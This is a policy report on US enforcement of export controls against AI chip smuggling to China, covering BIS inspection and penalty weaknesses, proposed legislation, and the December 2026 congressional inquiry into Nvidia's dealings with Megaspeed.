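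In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Those exports include goods of every kind, and most were presumably harmless. The ratio is also an imperfect guide to chip smuggling, since smugglers' papers name Malaysia or Texas as the destination instead of China. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reported a claim that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. One visit to a large data center can account for thousands of chips, so BIS could check many chips with few visits if it chose the right buildings.

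The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that the bureau haphazardly chooses which shipments to check. Most of the specialists interviewed, who select the shipments, did not know or use the bureau's targeting guidelines. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, another went back five years, and none had done a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records manually and with spreadsheets, and kept no record of why they picked one shipment over another. The audit concerned Russia and Belarus and did not examine chip exports, but the weaknesses are in guidelines and computer systems that are not specific to Russia.

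Where BIS posts its officers also makes violations harder to catch. In mid-2025, Singapore was the only city in Southeast Asia where BIS had an officer. Prosecutors have since described alleged smuggling routes through Malaysia and Thailand as well.

BIS specialists also notify the foreign government, the company or both before a check. This is hard to avoid in another country, but it gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly used that time to put labels and serial numbers on dummy servers. An officer who only counts machines and reads labels can miss this kind of fraud, which switching on a server would expose.

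Some checks never take place. Of 642 post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 99 still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, but those covered only $1.75 million of goods in total, so they included no large chip order. For 13 of the other open checks, analysts had failed to add Chinese parties with bad results to the agency's watch list, which would have brought more scrutiny to their later purchases. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, partly because the agency's computer system cannot send reminders. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations and plans to replace its computer systems.

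### Detection and investigation

Agents get leads from failed checks, shipping data, intelligence agencies and tips. Kurland (2024), then the deputy head of export enforcement, said in January 2024 that agents can inspect dual-use goods anywhere in the United States, detain shipments, issue subpoenas and arrest suspects. BIS detained 705 shipments and made 232 seizures in fiscal 2025. These powers are strongest before the goods leave the country. Once a server is in a warehouse in Southeast Asia, an agent depends on the local authorities.

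The agents are also overloaded. BIS said in a 2025 budget document that each field agent had 23 cases on average, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically had 6 to 10. (Elsewhere, the document gives 26 cases, plus 19 leads.) BIS said the workload kept agents from pursuing many potential violations.

The export cases that the department does pursue generally take four to five years from opening to closing, according to its Office of Inspector General. The government has five years to bring a case, and David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, has supported doubling that, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). Nvidia can release several generations of chips in four or five years, so even a successful case may come after the buyer has got most of the use out of the hardware. Workload may not explain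 every stalled case, and Congress is asking about a reported halt to the Megaspeed investigation.

### What a smuggler stands to lose

Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine under the U.S. Code. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty, which requires no proof of willfulness, at twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 after adjustment for inflation, whichever is higher.

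Peters told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that these penalties are too low to deter. A simple calculation shows what he means. Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $V$ and sells them at a 50 percent markup, which is near the low end of what smuggled chips reportedly fetch. If nobody catches him, he makes $0.5V$. If the government does, he makes nothing on the sale and pays a civil penalty of $2V$. With $p$ as the chance of being caught, he breaks even when

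$$0.5V(1-p) = 2Vp, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.5}{2.5} = 20\%$$

Below 20 percent, smuggling pays on average. The result depends heavily on the markup and on how much the government really takes:

| Case | Chance of being caught at which smuggling stops paying |
|---|---|
| 50 percent markup, penalty of twice the value | 20 percent |
| Chips sell for double the purchase price | 33 percent |
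| Government collects only a quarter of the penalty | 50 percent |
| Smuggler also loses the chips | 14 percent |
| Penalty of four times the value | 11 percent |

The third case may be the most realistic. A front company can empty its bank account, and its owner may live in a country that will not help collect the penalty. Epoch AI's median guess is that 25 percent of smuggling comes to light, which is above the 20 percent threshold, but that figure includes cases that only journalists have reported, in which the smuggler does not pay $2V$.

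The threat of prison can deter smugglers who would treat a fine as a business expense. But to imprison a smuggler, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully, and the defendant must be within their reach. Chang, the Super Micro manager in Taiwan, was still a fugitive in October 2026. The only known sentence in a chip case so far is short, at a year and a day. BIS counts 65 criminal convictions and 2,668 months of imprisonment from its investigations in fiscal 2025, but its list of cases includes people who smuggled guns, heroin and stolen cars. None of the first ten entries concerns AI chips, and the longest sentence among them, 16 years, went to a woman in a cocaine case.

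Through forfeiture, the government takes the goods or the proceeds from their sale. Forfeitures totaled $81.5 million in fiscal 2025. Forfeiture works best when agents find the chips before they leave the country, as they did in New Jersey. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in US exports, and it issued 29 against convicted parties that year. Losing export privileges would severely harm Super Micro or Nvidia, but the people behind a shell company would just set up another one.

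The same difference shows up in the penalties BIS has collected. Its civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but $95 million of that came from one company, Cadence, which makes chip design software. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, penalties totaled more than $258 million, of which $252 million came from Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment. Both settlements concerned sales to Chinese organizations on the Entity List. The settlements probably made other large American companies more careful, but a dealer in Shenzhen has much less reason to worry about them.

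### Companies that blacklisted companies own

A company on the Entity List can get around its restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with another name. BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 with the affiliates rule. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, individually or together, according to Thompson Hine's *White House announces one year suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). If one listed company holds 30 percent of a Malaysian distributor and another holds 25 percent, the rule covers the distributor. The Treasury Department has long used a similar test for financial sanctions.

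The rule lasted about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues' *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Just before the year ended, the agency extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) described the extension as part of the truce between the two governments. In response, China suspended its export controls on 16 US organizations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The affiliates rule will return after January 10 unless BIS acts again.

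The suspension of the affiliates rule has less effect on advanced AI chips than on less sensitive products, because the 2023 rules already require a license to sell those chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. For these chips, the affiliates rule would add joint ventures whose ultimate parent is elsewhere. It would cover many more sales of less sensitive products, which now need a license only when the buyer is listed. The rule would also require sellers to find out who owns their customers, though a determined buyer can hide its ownership by putting shares in a friend's name.

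### Sales through third countries

For a year after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, some sellers were unsure whether the older headquarters rule still applied. BIS had not made this clear, and lawyers writing on Mondaq described industry-wide confusion. During that time, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia might have bought chips without using false papers.

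In guidance dated May 31, 2026, which became news in June, BIS said the 2023 requirement had remained in force all along, wherever the subsidiary is located (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, criticized the guidance for letting companies that had bought chips without a license keep running them until further notice, and for putting no new duty on chip producers to check where their orders were going. BIS would also struggle to punish the sales made during that year, because a seller could argue that it had relied on the government's own announcement, which would make willfulness hard to prove. The guidance also didn't settle the status of checks on foundry customers. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, raised this gap in July (Senate Banking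 Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026).

A stronger interim rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, though the seller has to report those sales. The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule and restricts remote access by Chinese companies. A Southeast Asian buyer like Company-1 would now need a license before its first server shipped, so BIS would at least know about the order. But a front company could still use the exemption by claiming to be American, as Hsu's company claimed its customer was.

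The new rule will also send more applications to a licensing unit that is not growing much. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with ordering and writing it.

### More money and staff

Congress has already given BIS more money, though less than the administration wanted. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $192 million for enforcement and Congress provided $122 million. ARI (2026), which campaigns on AI policy, published a letter in April urging appropriators to grant the full $215 million increase requested for the agency for 2027. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators the same month that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges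 boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). He has put the return at 3 to 10 times an agent's cost.

Fiscal 2025 fits the low end of that range. Peters counted about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution against an enforcement budget of $87 million, but Cadence's civil penalty alone made up a third of the $278 million. Agents who have to justify their salaries with fines might also prefer to pursue rich companies that keep good records rather than the smugglers moving Blackwell chips, who have neither money nor records.

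A caseload two to four times that of the FBI and the absence of officers along known smuggling routes justify more staff, even without the revenue argument. The U.S. Congress' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a House bill, would increase the number of officers abroad. But more money alone will not fix the targeting, because a larger budget will not make analysts follow guidelines they ignore. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), from Congress's own auditors, told Commerce to improve its workforce planning before this expansion began.

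Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that represents exporters, points out that the 2027 request pays for agents but includes nothing to shorten the license backlog or give companies better guidance. The firm also cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. It is partly arguing for faster approvals, which its clients want. But guidance also helps enforcement, because a company that can't get an answer about a doubtful customer is more likely to guess.

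### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations. The Senate adopted an amended text (Congressional Record for May 20, 2026) and passed the bill unanimously that month (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Under the House version, an informant would receive 10 to 30 percent of any fine above $1 million that the government collects because of the tip (PolicyRisk, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). A penalty the size of Applied Materials' would bring the informant $25 million to $76 million. Foreigners could claim the reward, and employees could sue an employer who retaliated.

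A whistleblower program suits chip smuggling because warehouse workers, shipping clerks and compliance staff see things that an officer on a scheduled visit does not. A tip exposed the New York smuggling operation. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* argues that the program would probably pay for itself, since it would draw its funding from penalties and is modeled on a Securities and Exchange Commission program that has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade.

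Securities fraud, however, usually involves companies that can pay fines. If a clerk in Kuala Lumpur reports a shell company and BIS seizes the chips but never collects a fine, the clerk may get nothing. Congress could fix this by counting the value of forfeited goods toward the award. The bill would also give more leads to agents who already have too many, so its success depends on the staffing increase.

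A related bill, the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, would raise the maximum civil fine to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, according to the Office of Rep. Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). In the calculation above, that lowers the break-even chance from 20 to 11 percent, provided the government can collect the fine. Another bill before the U.S. Congress would give the government ten years to bring a case, which may help more than higher fines, given how long investigations take.

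### Making sellers check their customers

Sellers are better placed than BIS to notice a false customer, because they handle every order, while BIS visits only a few customers. The law already gives sellers some reason to check. Peters cited a $1.5 million penalty on Exyte Management, which failed to prevent transfers within a foreign country to organizations on the Entity List. Congress could go further and require sellers to take specific steps, such as confirming who owns the buyer and whether its data center exists.

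Industry's first objection is the cost. Tracing owners and resellers through several countries takes time and lawyers, and a small distributor has less time and fewer lawyers than Nvidia. That is a good argument for requiring checks only on orders above a certain size. A seller can easily cover the cost of a site visit on an order like Hsu's $55.6 million purchase from Lenovo, and Nvidia already makes such visits for some large installations.

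The objection about liability is harder to answer. Sellers fear punishment for what a customer does after the sale, or for deals that looked lawful at the time. Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's statements about earlier data center deals contestable, and warns that the rule's controls can reach people who had no part in the original transaction. One answer would be a safe harbor that protects a company from penalties if it carries out the required checks honestly but a buyer deceives it. Lenovo, which says Hsu deceived it, would presumably welcome that. But companies might then do only the listed checks and stop asking questions.

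A duty on the seller also depends on the seller's employees wanting to find the truth. Prosecutors allege that a senior vice president at Super Micro worked against the company's compliance team. A safe harbor would therefore need either auditors whom the sales staff cannot choose or evidence that does not depend on the seller, which is why location verification is attractive.

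## The congressional inquiry into Nvidia and Megaspeed

In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath. Many of the questions concerned Nvidia's customer Megaspeed, a data center and cloud computing company in Singapore. The members wanted to know whether Megaspeed had sent Nvidia's chips to China, whether Nvidia knew, and why the Commerce Department had reportedly suspended its own investigation of Megaspeed.

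### What committees can compel

Committees started with letters, which recipients are not legally required to answer. In early November the chairmen of three House committees asked Huang to attend a closed-door briefing. According to Mollenkamp, one of them, John Moolenaar, told reporters that they would subpoena Huang if he did not agree to a date. Companies answer such letters in large part because they could otherwise be subpoenaed.

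| Tool | Who can use it | What it compels |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing |
| Preservation demand | Usually a chairman | Nothing new, but it puts the company on notice |
| Records request under the 2018 export control law | The chairman or senior minority member of a committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" | The Commerce Department's license and investigation files |
| Transcribed interview | A committee | Truthful answers, if the witness chooses to come |
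| Public hearing | A committee | Truthful answers, but attendance only under subpoena |
| Subpoena | A committee, or its chairman alone where the rules allow | Testimony, documents or both |

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on December 3 that he would demand that the company keep every relevant document, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Destroying records to obstruct a congressional investigation is already a felony, but a company that has received such a demand can't plausibly say it didn't know about the investigation.

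Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, used the 2018 Act's records-request provision in July 2026 to seek records about foundry rules. The provision covers only records the Commerce Department holds, so a request could produce a BIS agent's notes on Megaspeed but not an email that stayed inside Nvidia. The Act sets no penalty if a department refuses, and the courts have not settled whether individual members of Congress can sue to enforce such rights.

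Huang and Teter both gave transcribed interviews, in which a witness can decline a question or leave. They spoke under oath, so a knowing lie would be perjury. Lying to a congressional investigation is a crime even without an oath. Either offense carries up to five years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove that the witness knew the statement was false, which is hard when the witness says he doesn't recall.

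If someone defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which can seek up to a year in prison. That is a serious threat to an Nvidia executive but less so to a cabinet secretary, because the Justice Department answers to the same president and has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's instructions. Committees can also sue, but a lawsuit can easily outlast a Congress. House subpoenas expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the new majority would have to reissue them.

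A committee can call witnesses during a criminal investigation, but the investigation makes evidence harder to get. Prosecutors usually refuse to share open case files, and a witness who fears charges can invoke the Fifth Amendment. The committee can compel that witness to testify by granting immunity, but this may ruin the prosecution. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because his immunized testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. According to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Nvidia has received subpoenas in criminal smuggling cases as a witness rather than as their focus. This probably made it easier for its executives to talk.

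Executive secrecy is the other obstacle. The president can claim privilege over advice from his officials, and intelligence agencies control who sees classified material. In November the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, asked for a classified briefing on Nvidia. Members who attend such a briefing can't publish what they learn.

Congress must also limit its investigations to subjects on which it could pass a law. Courts interpret that limit generously, and export controls clearly qualify, but a committee may not expose someone's private life for its own sake. It may examine Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive only where the relationship bears on chips, policy or intelligence.

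### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that it had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and Bloomberg later put its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House members that he did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how much revenue the sales had brought in.

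The suspicion began with the gap of about 111,000 H100-equivalents between Megaspeed's imports and the chips that Nvidia could find. The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China, since some may have been in crates or in a building that Nvidia hadn't visited. Megaspeed could also have kept the chips outside China and rented computing time on them to Chinese customers over the internet, which US rules did not clearly forbid in 2025.

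Megaspeed told reporters in 2025 that it complied with US export rules. Huang testified that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted Nvidia's chips.

### Nvidia's questions to the Commerce Department

In the spring or summer of 2025, Jensen Huang and two of his senior executives, Raymond Teh and Jay Puri, attended a meeting about a Singapore government investigation. A lawyer for Megaspeed also attended, as did Alice Huang, who was then one of Megaspeed's top executives and a subject of the investigation. She is not related to Jensen Huang. This account comes from Teter, who learned of the meeting by email, and from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), which the committee's Republicans published the day he testified.

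Teter understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on." He spoke with Alice Huang and the Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days. Soon afterward he spoke about what he called a "strange issue" with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to the agency's enforcement officials. Teter asked them about their Megaspeed investigation, and they reportedly replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing case.

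A supplier has good reason to ask such a question, since it needs to know whether to stop selling. But Teter asked it after his chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Alice Huang, who was under investigation. When committee members asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to her, he said one "must consider the possibility." By his account, the officials' reply gave him nothing useful to pass on to Megaspeed.

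That reply also suggests that the BIS investigation was still open in mid-2025, so if Commerce suspended it, it probably did so later. The suspension is known only from a press report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also faces questions about his role in keeping Megaspeed off a trade restriction list, presumably the Entity List, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Senate Panel Moves To Subpoena Commerce Secretary Lutnick* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has asked whether anyone told officials not to investigate because of President Trump's relationship with Jensen Huang.

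### When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed

The Justice and Commerce Departments have said that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, but Teter testified that he gave the order in October. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) quotes the transcript, in which Teter recalled saying "Let's block them" after Nvidia's staff went to inspect Megaspeed's facilities in Malaysia. Megaspeed had told the staff that they couldn't open crates because the Malaysian government was conducting its own inspection.

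Teter said Nvidia had not given the government the June date and that, as far as he knew, neither department had asked. He suggested that officials may have "read it in the reporting." If he is right, two departments with the power to demand Nvidia's records got a basic fact wrong that they could have checked with the company. Nvidia would also have left Megaspeed free to buy for some months after Nvidia's general counsel knew that two governments were investigating. Teter said only that he was sure Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed in October, so the company could have taken an earlier step that he didn't remember or know about.

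Moolenaar asked him why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, given that Megaspeed was on no government list. Nvidia had acted on its own suspicions, without a legal order, while the agency that could have issued one had been looking at Megaspeed since at least the previous year.

### Alice Huang and the intelligence question

The inquiry took its present form in the fall of 2026, when news organizations reported that the US government believed Alice Huang had spied for China. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair on November 8, and reports identified the woman as Alice Huang. He resigned on November 12. That day, the House chairmen asked for interviews with him and Teter, and Scott asked Jensen Huang to appear before the Banking Committee.

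The reports about her differ on how sure the government is. Inquisitr, citing CNBC, reports that US intelligence has concluded she was an asset for Chinese intelligence, while CBS News describes her as suspected of spying. The public knows of the intelligence only through the press, so readers can't tell which account is right. China has denied that she was spying for it. According to *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China's spy agency* (Stanciuc, 2026), the New York Times has since reported that other Megaspeed executives had contact with the agency. Chinese law requires citizens and companies to assist the country's intelligence services, so contact alone reveals little about what those executives did.

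The evidence about Jensen Huang's devices is firmer because it comes from his own testimony. He told the House committees that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his phone and computer in China at least once. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the devices held sensitive business information that Nvidia had not made public. He says he never gave her confidential information, but she could have seen it on the devices without his help. Nobody has publicly shown that she copied anything.

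Moolenaar has also raised the possibility that Chinese intelligence shaped Jensen Huang's views on export controls, which Huang has opposed more prominently than almost anyone. The timing counts against this. Huang said his contact with Alice Huang began in late 2023, but he had already warned publicly in May of that year that the controls could greatly damage American technology companies. He also had a commercial motive to oppose them because China was one of Nvidia's largest markets. A foreign intelligence service might still have learned from him what the administration was planning, but members of Congress can investigate that only with classified material.

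Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang as chief executive by the time he testified on December 1. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told senators Trump had called him twice during his absence and Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board about his return. The president's officials were therefore ready to vouch for a man whose company their departments were scrutinizing, though this doesn't show that the White House interfered in any investigation. While the directors were considering Huang's return, they asked Teter whether he would stay, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). Teter told the House committees that he had "personal feelings" about the reinstatement, partly because he believes Huang had withheld information from him.

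### The House interviews of December 1 and 2

Huang answered questions for nearly 12 hours from the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and on the select committee on China. In the 253-page transcript, he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He said he did not know or recall whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on it, or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

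Some of Huang's account is believable. Even by Bloomberg's figure, Megaspeed accounted for only about 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue in those years, and Huang said it was a small customer by the time of the block. But he had attended a meeting about the Singapore investigation and had 27 days to prepare. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness."

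Huang also said he had not known that Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's technology or that the Chinese military used its chips. He would defer to the government on military uses, he said. The members reminded him that he had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and repeatedly asked whether he stood by that statement. He pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures instead of answering, but no longer denied that smuggling occurred.

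Huang referred the members to Teter for many of the details, and they questioned Teter for nine hours the next day. The two men's accounts conflict most directly over the Megaspeed block. Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later," while Teter said he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted the decision. They also disagreed about who was in charge of export compliance. Huang said Teter had "ultimate control," while Teter called it a companywide effort, though he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to the legal team he ran.

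Mast said that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang (Paoletto, 2026, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said that Teter's testimony built on Huang's. Teter and Huang could honestly remember a conversation from a year earlier differently, and each had a reason to shift responsibility away from himself. A message from October 2025 telling Huang about the block, if one exists, would largely settle the matter.

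Teter's testimony also implicated Commerce in a matter that has little to do with Megaspeed. He said that in early 2026 Kessler sent him draft security conditions for selling H200s to China. He shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese companies, combined their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies. Officials often consult an industry before writing rules for it, but here the customers whom the conditions would restrict helped edit them, through a supplier that wanted the sales.

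The Chinese buyers also asked Nvidia to use two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, that press reports had linked to smuggling. When members raised those reports, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Such diversion matters under the licensing system because a license names a buyer and a use, and a chip can move from a shopping site to a military laboratory without crossing a border. On December 7, the chairmen cited the help for Alibaba in calling for further investigation (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026).

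### The Senate hearing of December 3

The Banking Committee questioned Huang in public for more than three hours. Scott opened by saying that national security "was jeopardized" and that the committee would find out who knew what and when. Warren told him that the main questions were how he had raised Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, rather than whom he had slept with, and why the government had let him do it.

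Huang's admission that smuggling was taking place went further than his answers two days before. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that he had come to see that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that until recently he had not understood Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

His denials covered only what he believed and what the government had told him. He wrote that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. He said he had not believed that Alice Huang was a spy and had never received a government briefing to warn him about her. If he received no warning, that reflects badly on the government too, because officials who suspected her had a strong reason to warn the head of the country's most important chip company. They may also have had a reason to keep quiet, since a warning can alert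 the person under investigation.

He also wrote that he "of course" knew China wanted the most sophisticated AI chips. On December 1 he had said he was unaware of Chinese intelligence's interest in his technology. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, but it is hard to see how someone could know that China wanted the chips and never consider that its intelligence services might be interested in them.

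Senators from both parties disputed Huang's candor. Warren accused him of lying to the public, investors, and perhaps regulators. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned his credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. Huang maintained that he had "made statements that were truthful," as Bell reports in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (2026). His earlier claim that there was no evidence of diversion is the hardest to defend, because by 2025 Singapore had charged three men over servers that allegedly contained Nvidia's chips. Those charges are evidence of diversion, though not proof.

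He also described changes at Nvidia, which has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang, and it has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Of these changes, the committee most directly addresses the problem the hearings exposed, because compliance staff who report up to the chief executive cannot easily question a customer with whom he has a personal relationship. How much it helps will depend on whether directors get information from the staff without going through Huang, and on how willing they are to overrule him so soon after bringing him back.

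### The subpoena for Howard Lutnick

Scott first asked Lutnick to testify on December 10. Lutnick backed out (Bragg, 2026, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*), then agreed to a closed-door interview, and on December 2 committed to a public hearing on December 17. At the end of Huang's hearing, the committee authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick changed his mind again. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, made the motion, which passed by voice vote with no audible objection (Faisal, 2026, *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*). Scott can now issue the subpoena without another vote.

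A court would probably not force Lutnick to appear before the current Congress ends. The vote still puts pressure on him to appear, because a president's own party rarely threatens a member of his cabinet with a subpoena. If Lutnick comes, he can still decline to discuss an open investigation or his conversations with Trump, the subjects senators most want to hear about. Kessler may be the more useful witness, since Teter says he dealt with him directly on both Megaspeed and the H200 conditions. Mast asked Kessler in November to appear before the Foreign Affairs Committee.

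Democrats are looking into the H200 decision separately. Wyden and Neal are investigating the licenses, and on December 7 Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Huang for more records about Nvidia's donations to Trump's White House ballroom. Blumenthal wrote that Nvidia committed $5 million in October 2025 and paid another $20 million a few weeks later. Five weeks after that payment, he wrote, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. He said the sequence had "every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme." The order of events fits that description, but Nvidia had been lobbying for access to China long before it donated, and proving a trade would require evidence of what the two sides said to each other. As a member of the minority, Blumenthal can ask for that evidence but can't compel it until control of Congress changes.

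### The charges against Shuwei Shao

The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced the December 8 indictment that added Shao to the Super Micro case. The indictment contains the first known charges connected to Megaspeed since the reports about Alice Huang. Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three counts of conspiracy: to violate the 2018 export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The case involves more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). At eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips.

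Before the indictment, outsiders had mostly inferred diversion from mismatched counts and anonymous accounts. Prosecutors now allege in court that orders placed for Megaspeed were part of a smuggling scheme, which they will have to prove if the case goes to trial. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Alice Huang or Nvidia in this indictment. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times.

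### Whether Nvidia knew

Under US export regulations, a seller counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true, and investigators can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoided the facts. Mast's phrase "willful blindness" is therefore a legal accusation. Huang's denial about restricted sales covers only customers that Nvidia believed would divert the chips, so a company that had avoided finding out could make the same denial.

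Some evidence shows that Nvidia knew others suspected Megaspeed. It knew that Commerce had checked Megaspeed's shipments in late 2024, and by the summer of 2025 its chief executive and general counsel knew about the Singapore investigation. This doesn't establish that anyone at Nvidia knew chips were going to China. BIS makes well over a thousand such checks a year, and most don't lead to a case. Nvidia also sent its own staff to look and cut Megaspeed off when they couldn't see everything, which a company that wanted to stay ignorant would have had little reason to do.

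The weakness Teter described lies mainly in how thoroughly Nvidia checked. He said his team had not physically verified every chip at Megaspeed and could not rule out diversion that was small or came later. He also indicated that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if his team had been unable to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips. A single discrepancy of that size could be a clerical error, but many of the dealers reporters found in China sold chips by the dozen, so a tolerance of 50 would miss diversions large enough to supply them.

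Nvidia may also have failed to tell its server makers about its sales block. It sells many of its chips to companies such as Super Micro, which build them into servers and sell those to the final customer. A buyer on Nvidia's no-sell list could keep ordering from a server maker that did not know about the list. Teter accepted that Nvidia must not ship to a manufacturer that it knows will supply a customer who is diverting chips. The public has not seen the records that could show whether Nvidia ever knew this about Megaspeed, including the reports from its site visits and its messages to server makers in 2025. Scott's preservation demand covers those records, but a committee would need Nvidia's cooperation or a subpoena to read them. Warren can already request Commerce's file on the 2024 checks.

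## Licensed sales to China and a congressional veto over them

Chinese companies can buy export-controlled AI chips legally if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses the sale. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the agency approved exports of almost 880,000 AI chips to China, but few had arrived by the following summer. Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months and give lawmakers 30 days to block sales of other advanced chips.

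### From the H20 to the H200

American policy on the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China, changed three times in 2025. In April the government began requiring a license to export it, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and parts it could no longer sell. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that month that the United States should sell China chips some way below its best so that Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American technology. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD, its main American rival, would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips.

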